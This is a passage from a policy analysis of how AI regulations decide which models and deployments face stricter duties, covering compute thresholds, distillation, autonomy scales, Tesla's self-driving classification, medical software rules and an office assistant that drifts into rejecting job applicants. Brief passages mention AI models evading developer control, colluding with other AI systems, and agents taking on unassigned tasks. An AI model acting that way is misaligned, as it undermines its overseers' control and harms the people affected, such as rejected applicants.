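The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is more specific about which risks to assess. It is voluntary, but a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that providers of systemic-risk models must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers set risk tiers linked to capabilities and add a safety margin for uncertainty. If a risk is unacceptable, they must restrict the model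 or hold it back until they have added safeguards and repeated the assessment.

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are an example of a direct test. The lower threshold concerns help with known kinds of weapons, and the higher one help with novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

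A company that defines the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result has a conflict of interest. Outside evaluators can reduce it, and the Code gives them a role. But the Commission's guidelines warn that external evaluation is still developing and that its methods may at first be inconsistent.

Capability thresholds work only for abilities that are still rare. A threshold for help with novel weapons separates a few models from the rest, but nearly any modern language model can read forty CVs and pick three, so a threshold for ranking job applicants would exclude almost none of them.

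### Autonomy as a property of the model

In the EU, autonomy can help put a model into the systemic-risk category. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria for designation, and the European Commission says that a model's level of autonomy or its tool use can be decisive. A model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore enter the category partly because it works well on its own.

The Code of Practice also requires providers to test models with tools and *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model plan, use tools and keep notes between steps. A model that answers a single question about computer security harmlessly may do much more when it can run commands, read error messages and try again. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the tests must be open-ended, so they can reveal abilities nobody was looking for. The Code also covers models that learn during use, and models that might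 collude with other AI systems or fail to coordinate with them.

California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. It also includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Autonomy therefore affects what a frontier developer has to assess, but not whether its model is a frontier model.

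All these rules concern what a model can do on its own. Removing the approval step from an office assistant changes only what the model is allowed to do, so a rule covering that change would need a trigger based on deployment.

### Why training compute is becoming a weaker guide

A model's performance increasingly depends on what happens after training. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord examines the shift towards using more compute at *inference*, when the model is producing an answer. The model may reason at greater length, or make many attempts and keep the best. Ord argues that if the extra compute is used mainly after release, it could derail governance based on training-compute thresholds, because a model below the threshold could perform like one above it.

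A model can solve more problems when it gets repeated attempts. Suppose it solves a certain programming problem one time in twenty. If it makes 50 independent attempts and an automatic test can recognise a correct one, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. The gain is smaller when the attempts repeat the same mistake, and picking the best attempt is harder without a way to check the answers. Still, what the model can do depends partly on how many attempts its user is willing to pay for.

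Ord considers the effects less clear when developers use inference during training, for example by having a model reason at length and then training it on the results. The EU's rules for counting compute cover some of this inference, because they include the compute used to generate private training data. They do not include the compute customers use after release.

Better scaffolding has a similar effect. A company can give an old model a browser, a memory and a way to check its work, and the model will complete tasks it used to fail, with no change in its training compute. The tests in the Code of Practice account for this to some extent, but a provider can only test a model with the scaffolding that exists at the time.

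*Distillation* trains a smaller "student" model on the output of a larger "parent". This creates a gap in the EU's compute count, because the student's total need not include the compute used to train the parent. Suppose a student with 20 billion parameters is trained on 10 trillion tokens, 2 trillion of them generated by a parent with 500 billion parameters. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating the parent's share of the data takes about 2 × 10²⁴, at two operations per parameter for each token. The total is 3.2 × 10²⁴, less than a third of the threshold, however capable the parent is.

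There is some reason to leave out all the parent's compute, since the student will usually be weaker than its parent, at least on unusual tasks. But an earlier New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The amended definitions do not include this clause.

Falling costs also weaken any fixed threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a much steeper fall than the average.

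Epoch AI's figures are for running models, not training them, so the training compute needed for a given ability may not also fall 13-fold a year. But part of the decline probably comes from small models that match older, larger ones, and small models usually take less compute to train. If the training compute needed for a dangerous ability fell by only a factor of three each year, a developer that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years.

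As compute gets cheaper, more developers cross a fixed threshold with unremarkable models, while abilities that once required a model above the threshold become available in models below it. The Commission can change the EU threshold without new legislation, but raising it to exclude the unremarkable models would leave even more models with those abilities below it.

The EU defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission does not interpret this as a fixed level. A model that qualified in 2025 could therefore be too far behind the leading models to qualify in 2028, even if its abilities had not changed. Dropping it from the category makes sense if society has adapted to those abilities by then, for instance by repairing the software flaws that such models can find. It makes less sense if the model can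 help with biological weapons, because its advice may be just as dangerous as before.

### The case for keeping a compute threshold

The best-known defence of compute thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), predates most of these changes. It argued that training compute was the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve closer scrutiny. It recommended using compute only as a first filter, with other evidence deciding which safety measures a model needs. The newer criticisms apply more strongly to a threshold that decides how a model is treated than to one that only decides which models to examine.

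Compute thresholds still have practical advantages. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one at present, because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Developers also have to reserve chips well in advance, so they usually know before training whether they will cross the threshold. Regulators can therefore get more warning from a compute threshold than from an evaluation.

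California has written similar criteria into its law. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend any updates. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition covers them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Benchmark scores would meet the first and last criteria poorly, because they are available only after training and a developer could lower them by putting less effort into the tests.

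More inference and better scaffolding also help the largest models, so training compute is probably still a reasonable way to identify the strongest models of a given generation. It is a much less reliable way to identify every model with a particular dangerous ability. In the EU, the Commission can designate individual models below the compute threshold, but someone first has to notice the distilled or heavily scaffolded model. The American definitions provide no comparable way to cover an individual model below the threshold.

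### A category that stays with the model

The main limitation for category drift is that nothing a customer does with the model affects the trigger. Suppose a developer uses 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That is less than a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. A company could connect this model to its payment system or hiring records, remove every approval step and let it run overnight. The company would then have an agent that can spend money or reject applicants, but the model would still be in the category it was in at release.

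EU law covers such changes through its separate duties for AI systems. Nannini and colleagues explain that the duties for an agent depend on where it works, what it does and whose rights it affects, so adding an integration can change them.

Companies that build on less capable models may also get less information about them. The Act exempts providers of free, open-source models from most documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. A company that builds a hiring agent on an exempt model may have no right to the technical documentation that a commercial provider would have to provide. The exemption is partly reasonable because anyone can download and test an open model, but a small HR department is unlikely to do so.

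The same independence from use is a strength when the model is above the threshold. Its provider has to assess and reduce systemic risks whatever customers build with it. If an employer connects the assistant to a calendar in March and to a payment system in June, the provider's duty covers both, even if nobody at the company has thought about the law. The duty also covers an agent that takes on a task nobody assigned, because it does not depend on an intended purpose.

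Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that it is more efficient and reliable for a model's provider to stop the model from reproducing sensitive training data or generating prohibited content than for thousands of downstream developers to each add overlapping safeguards.

But this upstream duty concerns systemic risk, which does not include most of the harm from a misused office assistant. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can misjudge a CV too. A bias that thousands of employers' tools inherit from one model therefore probably doesn't qualify, even though the definition also covers fundamental rights and harm that spreads at scale. A provider could follow the Code carefully, test for weapons and cyberattacks, and never check whether its model underrates older applicants.

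### Regulating the developer instead of the model

If compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, a law could focus on the company that makes it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They would regulate the largest AI developers as firms, much as banking law regulates banks. The rules could apply, for example, to companies whose spending on AI research and development passes a threshold. They argue that a rule about one released model can miss much of the risk, which comes from how the developer operates as a whole, including its security and its internal use of models.

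Regulating companies based on their spending would solve some of the counting problems. A small model that a covered company distils from its own large one would still come from a covered company, and a breakthrough in inference would not push anyone below a spending threshold. Spending is also easier to audit than capability.

California and New York already base developers' duties partly on revenue. Their laws cover developers based on compute, then impose heavier duties on those with over $500 million in revenue. Many of those duties concern the company's conduct, such as protecting unreleased models from theft and managing the risks of internal use. Both laws count the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large firm cannot avoid the heavier duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

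The main objection is that dangerous models need not come from large companies. California's legislature acknowledges in the law itself that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be necessary. Falling costs make this more likely. Revenue is a particularly weak test because a start-up could have billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell. A spending threshold would cover that start-up, but not a small team that distils someone else's model.

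Others could object that the rule would cover too much. A large developer may also make translation software and spam filters, and the size of the company does not make these dangerous. A legislator could limit the duties to the company's most capable models, but would then again need a compute threshold or an evaluation to identify them.

An entity-based rule could at least help regulators notice category drift by requiring large developers to report aggregate data on how people use their products. Anthropic's study of 400,000 coding sessions shows that a developer can sort its traffic by purpose without anyone reading each conversation. Regular figures on use for hiring, lending and medical advice would show whether general assistants were moving into those areas, though not which customers were responsible.

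## Triggers based on how the system is deployed

A deployment-based trigger depends on an AI system's permissions, its autonomy and the number of people it reaches. It can therefore respond when an administrator removes the approval step from an office assistant, a change that would not activate a capability-based trigger or bring the assistant under the EU's list of high-risk uses. Most such triggers for AI are still proposals, but similar rules already apply to driving automation, medical software and large online platforms.

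### Six facts about a deployment

A rule-maker could build a trigger from any of six facts. The examples continue the case of the office assistant that drifts into recruitment.

| Fact | Where the evidence is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What the system may read | Permission settings | The assistant gains access to hiring records |
| What it may change | Permission settings | It gains permission to send email |
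| Whether anyone can undo the change | The nature of each action | Staff can delete a draft, but not a rejection that someone has read |
| How often a person approves | Settings and approval logs | An administrator removes the approval step |
| How many people use it, and how many it affects | Licences for users; business records for everyone else | Twelve recruiters use it on 20,000 applicants a year |
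| How long it runs alone | Activity logs | It works through the night as applications arrive |

A system's permissions are the easiest to establish, because each grant leaves a dated record. Reversibility is harder to establish because an action can be undone after it has already had consequences. A company can withdraw a job applicant's rejection with a second email, for example, but by then the applicant may have taken another job. A rule based on reversibility would have to specify whether "reversible" means that the software can undo its action or that the person ends up no worse off.

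Running time is probably the weakest of the six, because it also depends on the model's speed. The number of actions between two human checks would be a better measure.

Autonomy has several parts. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) bases its five levels of autonomy on four questions: who carries out a task, who splits it into smaller ones, who starts it, and who can change how people and AI divide the work. The office assistant becomes more autonomous in one of these respects if each new job application starts it, even if a recruiter still approves every email.

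### Levels based on the user's role

Researchers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts scales for AI agents by whether they grade how well the agent performs tasks, the agent's role, or the role left to the user.

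*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the best-developed scale of the last type. The recruitment examples below apply its levels.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | In recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and asks for help | Asks for a summary of one CV |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work and can take over at any time | Splits a pile of CVs with the agent |
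| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback while the agent leads | Tells the agent which skills matter most |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck or needs a sign-off | Approves each rejection |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can only switch the agent off | Finds out afterwards who was rejected |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design choice, separate from its capability. They describe how one agent, with the same model, tools and research task, could work at each of the five levels. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator, but runs all day without supervision, has high autonomy and low agency. A trigger based only on the level of autonomy would put this harmless agent in the strictest category.

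They propose using the levels to issue *autonomy certificates*. A developer would submit an agent to an outside body, with evidence that it behaves at a certain level and no higher. The body would run its own tests and certify the highest level at which the agent may operate. The certificate would cover only one technical set-up, including the model, prompts and tools, in one environment. A change to either could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it, with a faster procedure for minor updates.

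The office assistant's certificate would need to be renewed if the assistant were connected to the recruitment database or its model were replaced. Standing instructions from the HR department would probably also require a renewal, because prompts are part of the set-up. But the certificate would stay valid if recruiters only began to type a new kind of request. The assistant would also still be at Level 1, since it acts only when they ask.

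To check a claimed level, Feng and colleagues suggest an *assisted evaluation*. Testers first run the agent without help. If it reaches a set success rate, it is at Level 5. If not, they add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it succeeds. The least human involvement the agent needs determines its level.

This test could mislead a regulator. An incompetent agent that never asks before acting would fail the first round and might succeed only with close human guidance. It would then receive a low level, even though in an office it would act alone and make mistakes. A regulator would have to record what the agent did without permission as well as how much help it needed.

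### Levels that move liability

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the European think tank interface, proposes five levels to help courts decide who should pay when an agent causes harm. An agent's level depends on how broad its tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and how much its tools can access. Unlike Feng's scale, this one therefore takes permissions into account.

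British law on self-driving cars is the model for triggers based on deployment. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the company responsible for the system, rather than the person in the driver's seat, is criminally liable for how an authorised car drives while it is driving itself. Under a 2018 law, insurers compensate victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

By analogy, an agent's users would bear most of the liability at the lower levels, and developers would bear more of it at Level 5. The paper is less clear about Level 3, where responsibility begins to shift according to its summary but users are still in charge according to a later passage. Soder and colleagues expect such a scheme to encourage developers to build in approval steps, because they would be less liable for an agent with real controls.

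They also warn that users may deploy very autonomous agents carelessly if those users expect someone else to pay. They propose that neither side should escape liability completely. The danger is greater for office software than for cars, because a carmaker decides how much its car can do alone, while an employer's administrator can remove an approval step. It would be strange if removing that step moved liability from the employer to the vendor.

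British law also requires the government to authorise a self-driving car before it goes on the road, but no such approval exists for agents. When Soder and colleagues wrote, no such cars were yet in use on British roads, so there was no experience to learn from.

### Continuous measures with adjustable thresholds

Any scale of levels turns gradual change into jumps. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, propose tracking three dimensions instead: who really makes the decision, how far the process runs without human intervention, and how responsibility is divided. Regulators would then set thresholds on these dimensions and adjust them over time. Engin and Hand compare this to the body mass index, which doctors calculate from height and weight, with thresholds at 25 for "overweight" and 30 for "obese."

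This approach can detect a change that nobody intended. Suppose a hospital introduces a diagnostic tool as an adviser, and doctors gradually stop disagreeing with it. The tool has gained decision authority, although the hospital's documents still describe it as advisory. Engin and Hand suggest that hospitals audit how often clinicians override such tools and set a threshold for stronger safeguards.

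The override rate is a useful but ambiguous signal. If doctors rejected 20 percent of a tool's suggestions in January and 4 percent in June, they may have stopped checking, or the tool may have improved. The hospital would have to compare the suggestions with what later happened to the patients to find out which.

Engin and Hand keep categories such as the EU's risk levels as anchors and would use their dimensions to make adjustments within them. They warn that thresholds that move too often would leave firms unsure of their duties. They also acknowledge that nobody has worked out standard ways to measure a system's position on each dimension. That is a serious gap if the measurements are meant to trigger legal duties, because a company can dispute a score much more easily than a list of permissions.

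### Reclassification after release

Ning and Ding, who gave the earlier example of a cleaning robot that becomes a companion, propose to classify systems by how deeply they are actually integrated into human life. They score integration as minimal, moderate or deep on four dimensions: computing, physical presence, social relationships and thinking. The pattern of scores puts the system into one of three tiers, and the social score has priority.

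Their most useful idea for category drift is to reassess a system after a major software update, after a period of use such as 12 months, or when users or other people report that relationships with it have changed significantly. If the system moved up a tier, its maker and deployer would get a grace period to meet the new duties.

The three occasions for review partly make up for one another's gaps. An update provides a clear date for a review, but the robot's new role as a companion involves no update, so it would come to light only through a report or a scheduled review. But if an employer removes the assistant's approval step a month after a yearly review, the next review is eleven months away, and perhaps 18,000 people will have applied by then.

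The tiers suit companion robots better than office software. Ning and Ding put diagnostic AI in the lowest tier because it forms no social relationships. A hiring agent that rejects thousands of people by email would probably belong there too. They concede that nobody has validated their combined scores, and that makers could design products to stay in a lower tier. They want accredited auditors to verify makers' own assessments, and affected people to have a right to challenge those assessments.

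### Driving automation

In driving, the level of automation already determines which law applies. The engineering body SAE International defines six levels, from 0 to 5, in its J3016 standard. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car can also bring itself to a safe stop, and a Level 5 car can drive itself in all conditions. California regulates Levels 3 to 5 as autonomous vehicles, which need permits, while Level 2 counts as driver assistance.

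The standard sets a feature's level by what its maker designed the finished product to do. A robotaxi prototype is therefore Level 4 even while a test driver sits at the wheel. This stops a company from escaping the rules by adding a human supervisor, but it makes the category depend on the company's intentions.

In 2020 Tesla let selected customers try a feature called Full Self-Driving on public roads, and its letters to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) linked the feature to Level 2. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, disputed this in JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021). Tesla's website described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Widen and Koopman argued that this was a Level 4 design, so the customers were driving autonomous vehicles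 without the right permit.

They also examined a letter in which Tesla wrote that a "final release" to the public would be at Level 2, which left open the level of the test version. Tesla could keep the feature in testing indefinitely and never make a final release.

Smith (2021), a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, reached a similar conclusion from the structure of the law. California had written rules for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver, so having a driver could not by itself exempt a car from those rules.

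The DMV eventually acted against the name but not the category. California DMV announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading terms. It objected to the same sentence that Widen and Koopman had relied on, but drew the opposite conclusion, that the cars could not drive themselves and the sentence was therefore false advertising. Tesla had by then added "(Supervised)" to the feature's name. It also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, avoiding a 30-day suspension of its licences, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

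California's current definitions give a maker less control over how its vehicle is classified. Under the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a vehicle is autonomous if it can operate at Levels 3 to 5 or if its maker designed it with that goal. The department may base its decision on any relevant information, including demonstrations, other agencies' reports and the media. An AI regulator could copy this rule by treating a vendor's demonstration videos as evidence of how autonomous its agent is.

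Software updates are still hard to cover with deployment-based triggers. Tesla promised buyers that it would keep upgrading their cars over the air, so a car can gain new abilities after it is sold. California has a special application for companies that want to change the operating conditions of a driverless testing permit. Only companies that already have such a permit file it, so the procedure does not cover a feature that stays at Level 2 while drivers rely on it more and more.

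Some Tesla owners rely heavily on Full Self-Driving, but the feature is still at Level 2 and the driver is responsible at all times, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*. In September 2026, a US congressman asked the federal road safety regulator whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after footage appeared of 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). The car stays in the less strict category even when the driver is asleep, although that category assumes an attentive driver.

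The dispute continues in Europe, where Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving "Tesla Assisted Driving" after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). EU member states may vote on approving the system on 15 December, according to the European road safety group ETSC (2026, *Q&A*). Tesla now aims to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only in cars that join its robotaxi fleet (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). The greater autonomy would therefore be available only in a limited area and within a fleet that Tesla manages.

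### Software that a clinician can check

American law on medical software has a trigger based on human review. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports a health professional's decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines
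- it supports the professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. To meet the last condition, a maker should explain in plain language what data the software uses, how it reaches its recommendations and what its limits are. Software for urgent decisions generally does not meet it, because the clinician has no time to check the recommendations.

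Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options counted as a device. Under the 2026 version, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Makers no longer have to add poor options just to stay unregulated, but clinicians lose a small prompt to think, since a list requires them to choose.

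The test works well for drift such as a hospital letting the software order a drug by itself, because the software then no longer supports a professional's decision, which was the reason for the exemption. It works less well when doctors stop reading the explanations, because the exemption requires only that they can review the basis for the software's recommendations, and nobody has to show that they do.

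The last condition is harder to interpret for language models because, as Reed and colleagues note, the models' explanations of their own reasoning are unreliable. A doctor can still check a recommendation that cites a particular guideline and the patient's test results. This check covers the medical grounds for the advice rather than the model's reasoning, but it may be enough for safe use.

### Thresholds based on the number of users

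The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, has a trigger based on size. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, have extra duties once the European Commission designates them. They must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, and pay for independent audits. Platforms and search engines must publish their user numbers at least every six months, and a designation ends if the number stays below the threshold for a full year.

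Even a simple count can lead to a dispute. The online shop Zalando is a platform because it carries products from outside sellers, and it argued that only some of its customers saw those products. The EU's General Court rejected the argument in September 2025. Because Zalando could not separate those customers from the rest, the Commission could count all of its more than 83 million customers.

The law fits AI services awkwardly because a service's size matters only if it is a platform or search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. By early 2026 the Commission was assessing the service but had not designated any standalone AI chatbot. But the law already covers AI features inside designated services. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the chatbot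 Grok on the social network X, which it had designated in 2023.

A threshold based on the number of users suits harms that grow with the size of the audience, such as the spread of false information. It would miss an employer whose twelve recruiters use a hiring tool to assess 20,000 applicants. A rule for hiring tools would have to use the number of people the system makes decisions about, which vendors usually do not know.

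### Inventories, logs and reports of change

All these triggers depend on someone knowing what the system can currently do. Nannini and colleagues regard an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects as the provider's most basic task under EU law. They consider this inventory more important than the agent's architecture, because most agents work similarly inside.

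Their examples show how one line in the inventory can change the legal position. A customer-service agent that searches a help page and issues refunds mainly triggers transparency and data protection duties. The same agent may become high-risk if the company connects it to decisions about credit or insurance. An agent that processes invoices may also become high-risk if it starts to assess people's creditworthiness.

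The employer could build the office assistant's inventory from the baseline record described earlier, adding when each permission was granted, who granted it and the groups of people affected. The employer could then check the inventory against the logs. If the inventory lists "reads shared files" but the log shows that the assistant sent 400 rejection emails, someone has missed a change.

The inventory is reliable only if the limits it lists actually constrain the agent. Nannini and colleagues argue that software outside the language model should enforce an agent's permissions. A model may fail to follow an instruction not to send email, but it can't send email from an account that lacks permission to do so. Only the account restriction therefore belongs in the inventory as a limit.

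No single party sees every change, so a workable rule would give administrators, providers and users each a short list of changes to report. These could include a new permission to act, the removal of an approval step or a new group of affected people. Other changes could wait for a periodic review.

Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, asks organisations to assess an agent before they deploy it. The factors include its access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether it can make changes or only read, whether its actions are reversible, and how autonomous it is. It then advises organisations to restrict the agent's permissions, give it its own identity so that they can trace its actions, and require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. They should also check that this oversight works and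 keep monitoring the agent after release.

The framework thus uses most of the six facts, but it attaches no legal duties to them and sets no thresholds. It is closer to a voluntary checklist for companies than to a trigger.

Formal standards are at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started an initiative on standards for AI agents, to help them act securely for their users and work with one another. In Europe, Nannini and colleagues report that the draft standard on risk management for the AI Act requires providers to consider a system's autonomy. Neither the Act nor the drafts have a legal category for agents. Nannini and colleagues also cite a report by The Future Society, a think tank, concluding that the European standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents.

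### Burden, privacy and false levels

Small firms may find these requirements excessive. A dental practice that lets an AI assistant book appointments has no compliance department, and its vendor may add features every month. Vendors could do most of the compliance work, because their software already stores the permissions and could produce the inventory automatically. The practice would then only need to confirm who is affected. Exempting small firms would be simpler, but it would also exempt a firm with five employees whose agent contacts 50,000 people.

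Logs create a privacy problem. A full record of an office assistant's work would contain applicants' CVs, employees' private questions and perhaps medical details. It would also let an employer watch its staff closely. But the content is mostly unnecessary for a trigger. A log could record that the assistant sent 400 unapproved emails to people outside the company, and omit the text. An investigator checking whether the emails were fair would need some of that text, so the company might have to keep some content for a limited time, with stricter limits on access.

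Providers and deployers also have a reason to declare a low level of autonomy, as the Tesla dispute shows. Basing triggers on a system's permissions partly addresses this, since an auditor can check permissions without asking what anyone intended. Considering any relevant evidence, as California does, also helps. Neither approach helps much with a claim about people's behaviour, such as "our recruiters make the final decision".

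The hardest problem for these triggers is approval that has become a formality. In Anthropic's data on coding agents, described earlier, people readily clicked through repeated prompts. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something risky may be about as dangerous as one that needs none. A rule that puts Level 4 in a lighter category than Level 5 could then reward companies for adding an approval prompt that everyone accepts. Reed and colleagues would leave it to regulated firms to keep approval from becoming a formality, through training and internal procedures.

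A company could measure the problem by planting errors. Suppose it hides 20 clearly wrong rejections among 1,000 drafts, with a safeguard against sending them, and a recruiter catches five. That 25 percent catch rate suggests that the approval step stops few mistakes. But with only 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 49 percent, so the company would need more planted errors or several rounds to estimate it more precisely.

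A regulator could require a minimum catch rate before human approval counts towards a lighter category. Companies would then have to demonstrate that approval works rather than just declare it. But the test would add work for people who already approve too much too quickly, and recruiters who know about it may be more careful only while it lasts.

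## The three kinds of trigger tested on the same cases

Each kind of trigger looks good on the examples its supporters choose. A list of sensitive uses suits a recruitment tool, and a compute threshold suits a model that could help someone make a weapon. Trying all three on the same cases gives a fairer comparison, with five questions to ask each time:

1. Does the trigger fire when the risk to people rises?
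2. Does it stay off when the risk has not changed?
3. Can the party responsible for checking observe the fact it depends on?
4. How cheaply can someone avoid it?
5. What does checking cost?

There is a trade-off between the first two. A trigger that fired at every software update would never miss a rise in risk, but it would usually fire when risk had not risen.

The function-based trigger is the EU's list of high-risk uses, and the capability-based trigger is the EU's presumption of systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. No law has a deployment-based trigger for office software, so the comparison uses an invented one. It applies when someone gives a system access to a new kind of record about people, lets it take a new kind of action, or removes an approval step.

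### The office assistant, stage by stage

The assistant from the earlier example begins by summarising documents and ends up rejecting job applicants by itself.

| Stage | Function-based | Capability-based | Deployment-based | Who has to notice, and how late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: summarises pasted text | Unsettled: may fire if the vendor did not exclude recruitment | Fires if the model is above the threshold | No | Vendor and model developer, before release |
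| 1: reads email and files | No | No | Fires | Administrator, the same day |
| 2: compares applicants when asked | Unsettled: may fire | No | Fires if an administrator connects the hiring records | Administrator, the same day; for the new use, the employer, perhaps months later |
| 3: ranks applicants, with human approval | Fires, if it has not already | No | Fires | HR team and administrator, the same day |
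| 4: rejects applicants unprompted | No further change | No | Fires | Administrator, the same day |
| 5: runs on a new model | No further change | Only if the new model crosses the threshold | No | Vendor, at once; the employer, perhaps never |

The function-based column is the least certain, because lawyers disagree about general-purpose products. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue that a system is high-risk only if someone has given it a specific high-risk purpose. One of their reasons is that under Article 25(1)(c), a customer that redirects an ordinary system to a high-risk use becomes its provider. That rule would be redundant if every general-purpose system were high-risk from the start. On their reading, the vendor of a general assistant has no high-risk duties at Stage 0, however vague its advertising.

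The Commission's draft guidelines, which appeared a month later, lead to the opposite result for a vendor that did not consistently exclude recruitment. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the draft as much-needed clarity. The Article 25 argument is weaker against the draft than against a blanket rule, because the article would still apply if a customer went ahead with a use the vendor had excluded. Until the Commission adopts final guidelines or a court rules, the same assistant could enter the high-risk category at Stage 0, 2 or 3.

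If the vendor did exclude recruitment, Stage 2 is still a borderline case, while the HR team's standing instructions make Stage 3 much clearer.

At Stage 4, applicants lose human review, but the function-based trigger changes nothing because the assistant is already in the stricter category. The deployment-based trigger fires on the day the administrator removes the approval step. It also fires at Stage 1, when the risk to applicants has hardly changed. That is a false alarm for hiring but a reasonable warning about privacy, because the assistant can now read the messages of everyone who writes to the company.

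Neither of these triggers fires at Stage 5, because the use and the permissions stay the same even though the new model may change who gets an interview. A rule-maker could add model replacement to the list of events, but then thousands of customers would have to do a review after a single upgrade, and most of them use the assistant for nothing sensitive.

It is also unclear who would have to assess the new version if the employer became the assistant's legal provider at Stage 3. The employer would have the provider's duties, but the vendor made the change and may not know about the recruitment work.

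The compute threshold takes the least work to check, because the developer does one calculation for all its customers. Software can read permission settings automatically. Checking how people use a tool takes the most work, because someone has to ask the recruiters what they type and ask again a few months later.

An employer can avoid both of the triggers that depend on its own conduct. It can leave ranking out of its written instructions or keep an approval button that everyone presses. Recruiters can also paste in hiring records instead of asking for a connection to the database, often without meaning to avoid anything.

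### Three contrasting cases

The assistant's risk comes mainly from a sensitive use. In the three invented cases below, the risk comes from access to important systems, permission to spend money, and what the model knows.

| Case | Function-based | Capability-based | Deployment-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with wide access to company systems | No | Only if its model is above the threshold | Fires |
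| Small, cheap model that makes payments | No | No | Fires |
| Frontier model in a chat window | Unsettled: may fire if the provider did not exclude listed uses | Fires | No, unless the rule counts users |

### A coding agent with wide access

A retailer lets a coding agent read all its source code, run commands and release changes to its live website. A bad release could expose customers' addresses or charge people twice. Writing and releasing software is not a listed use, so the function-based trigger does not fire. Hacker and Holweg give a similar example, an agent that writes and installs security updates on laptops worldwide but fits none of the Act's high-risk categories. The answer can depend on the customer, though, because, according to Nannini and colleagues, an agent that handles IT operations can be high-risk if it manages critical infrastructure.

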